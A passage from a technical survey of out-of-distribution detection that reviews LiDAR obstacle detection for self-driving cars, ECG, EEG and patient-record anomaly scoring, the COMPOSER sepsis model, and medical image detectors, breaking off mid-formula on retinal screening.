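Training on artificial anomalies is harder with LiDAR than with photographs. A real object's points get sparser with distance, so an object copied from another scan can have the wrong density, and it doesn't properly hide what is behind it. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead made anomalies from the road itself. Their program picks a small patch of road, pulls its far side towards the sensor and raises the points by 25 to 75 centimetres. Without the pull, the patch would look like a floating slab. This method raised the ensemble's AP on the test recordings from 5.2% to 10.2%.

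*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from the same research group, makes more varied bumps with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that graphics programmers use for natural-looking terrain:

1. Choose a random patch of road with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 metres.
2. Generate a Perlin pattern over the patch, so that neighbouring points have similar values.
3. Select the 30% of points with the highest values.
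4. Raise each selected point by up to 40 centimetres, depending on its value.
5. Keep the largest connected group and label it anomalous.

The network learns two logits for each class, one for familiar points and one for anomalies. In the best version, the anomaly score is

s = w × log( (F + A) / F )

where F is the sum of the exponentials of the familiar logits, A is the same sum for the anomaly logits, and w is a learned weight of at least 1. If F is 20 and A is 180, the logarithm is 2.3. If F is 200 and A is 2, it is 0.01.

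The weight w corrects for how common each class is. Vegetation makes up more than a quarter of the points in SemanticKITTI, a large set of labelled LiDAR scans, while bicycles and people are both very rare. A network tends to be less confident about rare classes, so a fixed score can wrongly flag a cyclist as an anomaly. The learned weight accounts for the usual pattern of logits for each class.

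With this method, AP on the test recordings rose to 61.3%, and FPR95 fell to 3.3%, compared with 58% for the ensemble. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* also tests the method's parts separately on the validation recordings, where the full method reached an AP of 74.2%. Without the learned weight, AP was still 58.7%. When the researchers replaced the bumps with unlabelled objects from the training scans, such as bins and lamps, AP fell to 2.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the artificial bumps rather than from a better way of reading the network's uncertainty.

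The results for whole objects are less impressive. To count as found, an object's predicted points must overlap the true ones by more than 50%. The new method found 26% of the objects in the test recordings, while relative energy learning found 34%. But the new method raises far fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that about 40% of the objects it reported were real, compared with 7% for relative energy learning. Some missed objects may have triggered an alarm with the wrong outline, which could still be enough to make a car slow down.

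Training on bumps barely affected how well the model recognised known objects. Its score for segmenting them fell from 52.7% to 52.4%, whereas training with the unlabelled objects as an extra class cut the score to 27.0%.

### Combining lasers and cameras

A flat piece of debris may be hard to see in a LiDAR scan but obvious in a photograph, so ReinSeg lets each small area of the scan draw on information from eight cameras. The camera information can change a point's feature vector by at most 10% of its length. Without this limit, AP fell from 35.7% to 18.4%.

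On the STU validation recordings, ReinSeg improved on LIDO, a LiDAR-only method with an average precision of 27.5%. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous points, LIDO produced 67.5 million false alarms and ReinSeg produced 20.6 million. ReinSeg's total is about 10,500 per scan, which is still a lot for a planning system to examine.

The cameras account for only part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with the same additions but no images, and it reached 33.0% AP. When they gave the full system photographs from a different place on the same drive, AP fell only from 35.7% to 35.0%. Their comparison omits the neural distribution prior, which had already reached 74.2% on the same recordings with LiDAR alone. That method trains on artificial bumps in the scans, while ReinSeg uses only artificial outliers among the network's internal features, and only in an early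 stage of training. Combining the two approaches may be worthwhile, but adding cameras has not yet made up for the lack of realistic training anomalies.

### Speed and tests on a moving car

A detector also has to finish before the car reaches the object. The table shows how far a car travels at 100 km/h while each system processes one frame or scan. The systems ran on different computers, so the comparison is rough.

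| System | Time per frame | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| ReinSeg | 0.046 seconds | 1.3 metres |
| LARAD | 0.073 seconds | 2.0 metres |
| Vision-language method of He and colleagues | 0.15 seconds | 4.1 metres |
| RbA | 0.18 seconds | 5.1 metres |
| S2M, which adds a second large model | 0.28 seconds | 7.7 metres |

These times come from powerful graphics cards, and Mu and colleagues leave tests on a smaller computer suited to vehicles to future work. Requiring an alarm to persist for three frames would triple the times in the table.

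A good score on STU doesn't show that a car could detect an object in time to stop on a highway. STU contains objects up to 150 metres away, but Nekrasov and colleagues score only points within 50 metres, because much of their training data has no labels beyond that. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h, even if it reacts instantly.

All the experiments in this section used recorded images or scans. In a closed-loop test, by contrast, the detector's output controls the car, so each decision changes what the sensors record next. If the car slows down after a weak alarm, it gets more time and a closer look, and may recognise the object as a harmless plastic bag. If it brakes hard for a shadow, the car behind may hit it. Recorded data can't show either effect, or whether the car would act on a correct alarm. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe,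 Arizona, the car detected something ahead but did not brake in time.

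## Detecting unfamiliar physiological signals and patient records

A car can slow down for any unknown obstacle, but hospital staff often need to know why a patient's signal looks unfamiliar. If an ECG electrode has come loose, a nurse should reattach it and record again. If the patient has a disease that was not in the model's training data, a second recording will look just as unfamiliar, and a doctor has to read the ECG.

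### Kinds of unfamiliar data

Besides ECGs, hospitals use electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Smartwatches and finger clips use photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and measures how the returning light changes with each pulse of blood. Some models instead take a table of vital signs and laboratory results as input. Any of these inputs can be unfamiliar to a model for several reasons, which call for different responses.

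| Reason | Example | Useful first response |
|---|---|---|
| New condition | An EEG of a seizure type absent from training | A clinician reads the signal |
| New patient group | A newborn, for a model trained on adults | A clinician decides, until staff have tested the model on newborns |
| New device | A home ECG recorder, for a model trained on hospital ECGs | Developers test the model and perhaps retrain it |
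| Poor contact or movement | A loose electrode, or a watch slipping on a runner's wrist | Staff or the patient record again |
| Missing values | No recent blood test in the record | Staff order the test if it matters |

The model may still label an unfamiliar recording correctly, unless the patient has a condition that none of its labels covers. A recording can also be unfamiliar for more than one reason. For example, a patient may be too ill to keep still, which makes the ECG noisy, so a clinician should also check the patient if the recording fails repeatedly.

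An anomaly score alone doesn't show which row of the table applies, so a hospital needs other information, such as a separate check of signal quality.

### An ECG test from start to finish

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether a classifier could detect kinds of heartbeat that it had never seen. They used the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a set of 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people. Their first test had five steps:

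1. They used 28 recordings for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing, so that no patient's beats appeared in both the training and the test data.
2. They removed two kinds of beat from the training data. In right bundle branch block, the electrical signal reaches the right side of the heart late. Atrial premature beats start too early, in the heart's upper chambers.
3. They trained a network on the three remaining kinds, using windows of 260 milliseconds.
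4. They computed an energy score for 21,222 familiar beats and 1,331 held-out beats from the test patients. Before computing it, they clipped unusually large activations near the end of the network, a technique called ReAct.
5. They compared the scores with a threshold.

The AUROC was 97%, compared with 70% for plain confidence. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar beats, the results were

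held-out beats caught: 1,255 of 1,331
false alarms: 0.05 × 21,222 ≈ 1,061

About 54% of the alarms were therefore real. With confidence as the score, the same rule caught just one of the 1,331 held-out beats, which nobody could have guessed from an AUROC of 70%. (The paper defines its FPR95 as the share of familiar beats flagged, but its other figures fit only if it is the share of held-out beats accepted, so these calculations use the second meaning.)

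Two further tests were harder. The third used INCART, another collection of ECGs.

| Held-out beats in the test data | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, energy with ReAct | Held-out beats missed, energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,254 right bundle branch block, 77 atrial premature | 70% | 97% | 6% |
| 2,457 premature ventricular | 72% | 85% | 55% |
| 290 atrial premature (INCART) | 14% | 70% | 100% |

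The detector missed 76 beats in the first test, almost exactly the number of atrial premature beats. The published results don't separate the two kinds, but the third test suggests that the missed beats were atrial premature beats, since the detector missed all 290 of them there. Such beats often have a nearly normal shape and stand out mainly because they come early. A window of 260 milliseconds is too short to show the gap since the previous beat, so the network may not have had the information it needed to detect them.

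The good result in the first test is also somewhat optimistic. Yu and colleagues chose the clipping level using test data that contained held-out beats, which a hospital could not do for an unknown disease. The thousands of beats came from only ten test patients.

### Unlisted diseases and noisy recordings

Ibrahim and colleagues held out whole disease groups instead of single beats, and they compared classifier uncertainty with filters applied to the ECG before classification. One filter, Deep SVDD, is a network trained to map familiar ECGs close to one fixed point, and its anomaly score is the squared distance from that point. Another is an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs the ECG, and its score is the reconstruction error. The uncertainty scores were the mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout and from a deep ensemble.

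The table gives the best average AUROC for each method. ST/T changes are abnormalities in the part of the trace that records the heart's recovery between beats, and hypertrophy is thickening of the heart muscle.

| Method | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T changes | Heart attack | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
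| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 | not tested |

Filters were better at detecting two of the diseases and uncertainty at detecting the other two, so a hospital that expects unknown diseases of every kind has no obvious choice. None of the disease results is strong. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.77 would mean catching only about 27% of the unlisted cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

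Severe noise was much easier to detect than diseases, though the comparison is rough because the noise recordings came from a different collection, made with a single pair of electrodes during daily activities. The autoencoder needed only about 10 milliseconds per recording on a small chip. A monitor could run such a check first, prompt for a new recording if the recording is too noisy, and then use a second score to decide which clean recordings a doctor should review.

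In a second experiment, the researchers added electrode noise to about 16.5% of the recordings and tested complete systems. A decision counted as correct if the system accepted a clean, familiar ECG and got all its diagnoses right, or if it rejected a noisy or unfamiliar one. Putting Deep SVDD before the classifier raised the share of correct decisions by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with diagnosing every ECG.

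When heart attacks were the held-out disease, the filter system and Monte Carlo dropout had almost the same share of right decisions, 62.6% and 62.5%. The filter system rejected 35% of the ECGs to reach that result, whereas dropout rejected 47.5%. It also used much less energy, because a filter can reject an ECG before the classifier runs. In millijoules per ECG:

filter system: 0.79 + 0.65 × 1.75 ≈ 1.93
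Monte Carlo dropout: 30 × 1.75 ≈ 52.5

Here 0.79 is the filter's consumption, 1.75 is the consumption of one classifier run, and 0.65 is the share of ECGs that the filter accepts. Dropout with the full-size classifier was also slow. It took 41 to 61 seconds on the chip's main processor to assess ten seconds of ECG, so a wearable monitor would fall steadily behind.

The researchers chose each system's rejection threshold on the test data, so a real monitor would probably do worse. The scoring gives a correct rejection the same credit as a correct diagnosis, although a rejection leaves the patient without a diagnosis. Two of the researchers work for NXP, which makes the chip.

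### New condition, new patient or new hospital

An anomaly test can mix up these causes if the unfamiliar recordings also come from different people or places. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, using 11,296 fifteen-second EEG windows from 206 patients. They trained classifiers on three of four common seizure types at a time, then tested seven anomaly scores on the fourth type and on four rare types.

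Of the seven scores, Mahalanobis distance detected the rare types best, with an average AUROC of 0.66. For the held-out common types, all seven had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. One likely reason is that two of the common types are catch-all labels for seizures without clear signs of a more specific type, so they overlap with the others. The classifiers were also only moderately accurate at their main task, averaging 55% to 74%.

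For one of the catch-all seizure types, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.60 for new patients but only 0.51 for patients whose other seizures were in the training data. A model may therefore be less likely to flag a new kind of seizure in a patient whose data it was trained on. For the other catch-all type, the AUROC was 0.53 for both groups. The system rejected almost none of the held-out windows from most patients but many from a few, so the average detection rate is a poor guide to the rate for any one patient.

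A change of hospital can have a similar effect in ECG tests. Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, trained models on Chinese ECGs with nine diagnoses. On the same diagnoses, their deep ensemble's classification AUROC fell from 0.90 on other ECGs from the Chinese collection to 0.83 on American ones and 0.72 on German ones. Their held-out diseases, heart attacks and hypertrophy, also came from the German collection, so high uncertainty on those recordings could come from the new disease or from the new hospital. Comparing those recordings with German ones of familiar conditions would help separate the two causes.

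New devices also raise uncertainty. *From clinic to couch* reports that Monte Carlo dropout consistently gave higher uncertainty when an ECG model was given a different type of recording. Training with a larger share of ECGs recorded for telemedicine raised accuracy on 1,000 such recordings from 91.7% to 94.8%. Even before that change, the model was right on about 11 of every 12, so the higher uncertainty was a better reason to retrain it than to reject all of these recordings and call a doctor for every patient.

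### Uncertainty in pulse signals

QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) compares eight ways of estimating uncertainty from PPG signals, including Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, temperature scaling and conformal prediction. QUMPHY is a European project in metrology, the science of measurement. Its researchers trained networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and to estimate blood pressure.

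No method was best overall. The ranking changed with the task, the way of expressing uncertainty and the measure of reliability. It also depended on whether the researchers measured reliability over the whole test set or within smaller groups.

The last difference arises because opposite errors can cancel in an average, as in the single-bin calibration example. If a model predicts a typical error of 5 mmHg for half its patients and 15 mmHg for the other half, but the real typical error is 10 mmHg for all of them, its uncertainty looks reliable over the whole test set but is wrong for every patient. QUMPHY recommends checking smaller groups because a doctor often has only one or a few measurements of a patient.

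QUMPHY's measures mainly compare uncertainty with prediction error, so they don't directly show whether a method detects unfamiliar signals. They still matter for setting an alarm, because a threshold selects the patients with the highest uncertainty. If the uncertainty estimates are unreliable for those patients, the alarms will be unreliable too, even if the estimates are good on average.

### When uncertainty fails on patient records

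Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) report the main negative result for patient records in *Trust Issues*. They trained models to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. The data came from MIMIC-III, which covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, which covered 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. They summarized each stay as 588 numbers, such as the lowest heart rate in the first 24 hours.

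The researchers tested Monte Carlo dropout, a variational Bayesian network, three kinds of ensemble, and single networks with and without temperature scaling. They compared these with two methods that model the patient data directly, an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA). PPCA learns how values usually vary together.

To test the anomaly scores on corrupted data, the researchers picked one of the 588 numbers at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test patient's record. A good anomaly score should rise as the error grows. But for most of the neural networks, the AUROC fell well below 0.5, which means they were more confident about the corrupted records than about the originals.

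This agrees with the theorem about ReLU networks described earlier. Suppose a patient's glucose value adds 0.1 to the gap between the logits for "dies" and "survives". If a data error multiplies the value by 1,000 and its weight in the network stays the same, glucose adds 100 to the gap. The model then predicts death with nearly 100% confidence, whatever the other values are.

This failure did not occur in the autoencoder, PPCA, the variational network or the anchored ensemble, which keeps its members different by tying each one to its own random starting point. But the variational network was poor at the main task, predicting deaths, with an AUROC of about 0.62 compared with about 0.85 for most of the others. The researchers suspect that its high uncertainty came from a poor fit to the data.

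They then removed one group of patients from training and used it as the unfamiliar group. The groups were based on age, sex, ethnicity or diagnosis, such as epilepsy or kidney failure. The models could detect only newborns. For all the other groups, every neural uncertainty method failed, as did the autoencoder and PPCA.

**Changed protocols.** The researchers did the same with planned and emergency admissions to imitate a change in how patients reach intensive care. The models' uncertainty was barely better than guessing at identifying emergency patients in the Boston data as unfamiliar. This matters because the models did not predict these patients' deaths accurately either, with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74. A hospital could treat several such patients before anyone noticed the problem.

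The last experiment tested the models on data from new hospitals. The researchers trained them on one data set and treated the other as unfamiliar. The two data sets hardly overlapped when plotted together, and the autoencoder and PPCA separated them best. The variational network and the anchored ensemble did well when trained on the Boston data, but not when trained on the other set. Failing to flag unfamiliar data mattered less here, because the models predicted deaths about as well on the new data as on the familiar data.

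Later work has not overturned these results. The ensemble experiment on hospital records described earlier had moderate success, but its unfamiliar patients were newborns, the one group that Ulmer and colleagues could already detect. Ibrahim and colleagues' ECG results show that uncertainty can outperform a separate filter on some data, but not by enough to rely on uncertainty alone. Comparing each patient's record with stored examples before making a prediction is a more practical change.

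### A sepsis model that can withhold its answer

COMPOSER predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every hour from a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, developed it using records from 515,720 patients in two US hospital systems. It checks each hour of data in four steps:

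1. It gives less weight to older measurements, then condenses the data into a short feature vector.
2. It compares this vector with two stored sets of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
3. For each set, it computes a conformal p-value, the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. If either p-value is above 0.05, it predicts the risk of sepsis. Otherwise, it labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.

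Suppose 3% of the stored sepsis examples and 8% of the stored non-sepsis examples are at least as unusual as a new patient's data. COMPOSER makes a prediction because the second figure is above the 5% threshold. If the second figure were 4%, both would be below the threshold and COMPOSER would withhold its prediction.

The system withheld between 14% and 25% of its hourly predictions, depending on the hospital and department. In intensive care, it withheld 25% to 28% of predictions for hours without sepsis and 12% to 14% for hours with sepsis. In emergency departments, it withheld 14% to 16% for hours without sepsis and 7% to 10% for hours with sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had predictions withheld for every relevant hour.

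Those rates are well above the 5% that the threshold might suggest. Shashikumar and colleagues selected the stored examples by how many values were missing and how accurately the model predicted them. Selecting them this way, rather than at random, breaks the assumption behind the conformal guarantee. "Indeterminate" can therefore mean that the patient is new to the model, or that the record is incomplete or hard to predict.

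In the second hospital system's intensive-care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network. In a unit with 20 beds, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. But the ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's treatment of older measurements, so the check may not explain the whole difference. The share of alarms that were true was almost the same for both, 24.3% and 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in false alarms.

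The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest separating cases with many missing values, where ordering more tests could help, from those with fairly complete records. They also propose tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month, since a rise could mean the model needs updating.

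*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that still rejects unfamiliar records but sends cases with an uncertain risk score to a language model. The language model evaluates sepsis alongside conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and influenza.

### What happened in the hospital

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. When the model predicted sepsis, it alerted a nurse, who could notify a doctor. The study compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

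After the launch, 9.5% of these patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends and patient characteristics predicted 11.4% without the alerts, so the estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). Patients also received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments 53.4% of the time, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

The estimate depends heavily on that statistical model. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from a predicted rise that did not happen. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other. The study had no comparison group during the same months, so greater attention to sepsis could also explain part of the change. Boussina and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the alerts caused the fall in mortality.

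The study shows even less about the "indeterminate" label. Both departments used the complete system after the launch, so no group received the same predictions without the label. The analysis also covered only patients who had sepsis, whereas the label's main purpose is to prevent false alarms for patients who don't. It did not measure whether those patients received unnecessary antibiotics.

To test the label itself, a hospital could use the same sepsis model for every patient but allow the model to withhold predictions only for a randomly chosen group. The hospital could then compare false alarms, missed cases of sepsis and unnecessary treatment between that group and the other patients.

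## Detecting unfamiliar medical images

As with ECGs and patient records, a medical image can be unfamiliar for reasons that call for different responses. A classifier that separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease has no correct label for a stroke patient's scan. A more basic mistake is an image of the wrong body part. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) lists misrouted scans among the common failures in hospitals, such as when the image archive sends an abdominal scan to a program for lung tumours. The model should refuse both the stroke scan and the abdominal scan.

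Under covariate shift, one of the model's labels still applies to the image. A patient with Alzheimer's disease still has it when scanned at another hospital, and a mole is still either malignant or benign when a dermatologist has drawn an ink mark beside it. Ideally the model still classifies the image correctly, but it may not be able to. In the skin experiments in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026), classification accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on photographs with black ink and by 20 points on those with purple ink.

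In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) decide whether images are unfamiliar by considering whether the classifier is likely to stay reliable on them, as well as whether its labels still fit. They count CT scans as unfamiliar to a classifier trained on MRI scans, even when both show the same patients, because CT shows brain tissue shrinkage less clearly.

### From everyday photographs to medical images

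Gutbrod and colleagues assembled 14 datasets into three medical tests and ran 24 detection methods on each. The classifiers had the following tasks:

- MIDOG: sort small crops of tissue slides into dividing cells, cells that merely resemble them, and everything else.
- PhaKIR: name the surgical instrument in video frames of gallbladder operations.
- OASIS-3: separate healthy people from Alzheimer's patients on MRI scans of the brain.

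For MIDOG, the near anomalies were other tumour types, some from dogs. For PhaKIR, they were instruments from other operations, and for OASIS-3, they were strokes, brain tumours and CT scans. The table gives the AUROC in percent for six of the methods.

| Method | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several weighted layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
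| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| Confidence | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 55.8 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 53.0 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

On average, confidence and energy scores did no better than guessing. Methods that lead on everyday photographs often failed on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues found that feature-based scores generally did better on medical images, while output-based scores did better on photographs. In a newer comparison, *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), generalised entropy had an AUROC of 87% on ImageNet but only 58% on the three medical tests.

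In the surgical videos, the classifier was more confident when it labelled unfamiliar instruments "grasper" than when it gave familiar ones that label. Its average confidence was 94% for robotic instruments it had never seen, from operations on pigs, and 79% for familiar instruments. The features of the robotic instruments lay close to those of the grasper, so the classifier labelled almost anything it didn't recognise "grasper". On these frames, the output-based methods had an average AUROC of 34%, well below chance.

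Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature distances work better on medical images because these images vary less than everyday photographs and have fewer classes, so that familiar features form tighter clusters. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

The method at the top of the table measures Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and learns how much weight to give each layer from validation data that include unfamiliar images. It relies heavily on early layers, which respond to edges and colours. On MIDOG, it almost perfectly detected slides that differed in tumour type, species, scanner and laboratory, and it detected a change of scanner alone with an AUROC of 99%. It did much worse on slides from the original scanner and laboratory that differed only in tumour type. In a hospital, this detector could reject nearly every slide from a new scanner, including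 slides that the classifier reads correctly, and still miss many slides of a new disease.

The learned weights also transfer badly. Krumpl and colleagues found that early layers were best for some tissue slides, middle layers for surgical videos and late layers for ImageNet. Their own method, PRISM, uses only familiar images:

1. Join features from early, middle and late layers into one long vector.
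2. Find the 512 directions in which familiar images vary most.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance within these directions.
4. Compute the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside them.
5. Multiply the two numbers to get the anomaly score.

PRISM averaged an AUROC of 94.9% on the medical tests and 90.0% on ImageNet, while the method with learned weights averaged 98.4% and 54.4%. These averages are higher than the figures in the table because they include far anomalies. PRISM is the safer choice for a hospital that has no examples of its future anomalies, although its average does not show whether it detects new diseases or mainly new equipment.

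### Why red ink is easier to detect than black ink

Anthony and colleagues found that the colour of an ink mark strongly affects whether a detector flags it. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using about 25,000 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested detectors on photographs that contained ink or colour charts. They evaluated 40 detection methods in 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks, which also covered chest X-rays and industrial photographs of pills and metal nuts. They labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the added object.

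With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. One might expect the reverse, since red ink resembles the reddish-brown lesions in the training photographs and black ink does not. The researchers named the effect after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

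Most of the 40 methods showed some version of the effect. On the real skin photographs, the average AUROC fell by 7.1 percentage points for methods based on hidden features when the artefact's colour differed from that of the lesions, and by 1.5 points for methods based on the end of the network, such as confidence. Despite the smaller drop, methods in the confidence group were not consistently better detectors. On colour charts in dissimilar colours, the Mahalanobis score still reached an AUROC of 95%, while no method in the confidence group exceeded 77%. On ink in dissimilar colours, the Mahalanobis score reached only 64%, and several methods in the confidence group did better.

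Photographs with red objects might also differ from the others in other ways, for instance by coming from a different clinic. To check this, the researchers changed the colour of the charts but kept their texture and the rest of the photograph. When they turned red, orange and yellow charts black, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 96.7% to 93.8%. When they gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion, the AUROC rose from 95.4% to 96.1%. These differences are much smaller than those for ink. With nearest neighbours, the AUROC fell after both changes, so the recolouring itself may have affected the results.

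The chest X-ray experiment is better evidence that the effect depends on which image features the classifier has learned to use. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on an X-ray, and then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The AUROC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for the bright squares.

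Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how feature-based methods treat variance. As with the tall ECG trace earlier, the Mahalanobis score gives little weight to directions in which familiar inputs vary widely. Lesions and skin vary a lot in colour, so a large difference in colour may add little to the score. The researchers tested this by measuring how well each direction in the feature space separated objects in similar colours from those in dissimilar colours. Directions that separated them better tended to have higher variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This moderate correlation can explain why the ink's black colour adds little to the score, but it is less clear why red ink should score higher.

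The researchers first tried randomly varying the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. For nearest neighbours, a strong version of this narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar ink from 15.5 points to 10.3, but cut the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. For another method, it widened the gap from 6.0 points to 9.8. They then tried removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour before computing the anomaly score. They chose these directions using colour charts and tested the removal on ink, where the gap narrowed for several feature-based methods. Removing the directions worked more consistently than varying the training images and doesn't require a new classifier, but a developer still needs examples of objects in different colours to find them.

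The size of the ink effect is uncertain. Only 22 photographs contained red ink and no other colour, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. Repeating the experiment with 25 trained networks shows that the result does not depend on one training run, but all 25 were tested on the same 22 red-ink photographs. The researchers also chose the best settings separately for each kind of object, and with some layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. A clinic should therefore test its detector with every colour of pen its doctors use.

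### Tumours outlined on the wrong scans

Many medical models outline a structure instead of naming a disease. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained a segmentation model to outline lung tumours on CT scans, then gave it scans of people with other conditions. It usually outlined a "tumour" anyway, and outlined nothing for only 10% of patients with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), 32% of patients who had tested negative for COVID-19, 32% of patients with kidney cancer and 34% of people with a healthy pancreas.

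The model can assign high confidence to these false outlines. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing each group from lung cancer patients. Confidence and energy are averages over the pixels the model marked as tumour.

| Method | Embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.6 | 86.6 | 95.7 | 94.6 |
| Energy | 88.6 | 89.3 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
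| Mahalanobis | 87.3 | 84.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| RF-Deep | 95.8 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Confidence worked better here than in Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, but a threshold that accepted 95% of lung cancer scans also accepted 38% of the embolism scans. RF-Deep, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's proposed method, accepted 15%. It takes several blocks of the scan around each outlined "tumour", extracts the segmentation model's features from them and feeds these to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The random forest is trained on labelled examples of both lung cancer and other scans, and as few as 20 of each can be enough.

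RF-Deep has an advantage over the other three methods because it trains on examples of the anomalies. It also reached an AUROC of 94.7% for patients with COVID-19 and 97.3% for patients with breast cancer, two groups absent from its training data. The breast cancer result is the stronger evidence, since the COVID-positive scans come from the same archive as the COVID-negative scans used in training.

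The method had trouble with small outlines. When the outlined volume was below about 4 cubic centimetres and the detector had no information about which condition to expect, it accepted 69% of the embolism scans as lung cancer. A busy radiologist may not question a small false tumour. A hospital can treat a scan with no outline as a warning in itself, because fewer than 3 of 98 lung cancer scans produced none.

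Roy and colleagues used a similar strategy for dermatology in 2022, with rare skin conditions as the training outliers. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan note that this is practical when developers can identify such conditions in the training data.

Disagreement between repeated runs can also reveal an object that feature distances miss. Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, studied a model that turns a plain CT scan into an imitation of a scan taken with contrast dye, which makes blood vessels easier to see. None of the training scans contained a stent, a tube placed inside a blood vessel. Five of six uncertainty methods detected slices containing stents with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85, while a nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.43 to 0.44.

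The result is the opposite of the pattern in OpenMIBOOD, so a hospital can't assume that feature distances are always better for medical images. However, it comes from only 18 patients with stents, and the five successful methods needed 400 runs of the model, which took 42 to 55 seconds per test case. The highest uncertainty was not always on the stent, so a doctor may be able to see from the map that something is wrong but not where.

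### Dangerous misses in retinal screening

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, was an early use of referral by uncertainty. Leibig and colleagues (2017) and Band and colleagues (2021) studied systems that refer the most uncertain retinal photographs to a doctor. But a single uncertainty score doesn't distinguish minor doubts from serious ones. A photograph that could show either of two mild grades may get the same score as a photograph that could show either a healthy eye or an eye that needs urgent treatment.

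*Not Just How Much, But Where* divides epistemic uncertainty among the classes. A Bayesian network makes several predictions for the same photograph. For each class k, let μₖ be the average probability and σₖ² its variance across the predictions. The contribution of that class is

Cₖ = σₖ² / (2μₖ)

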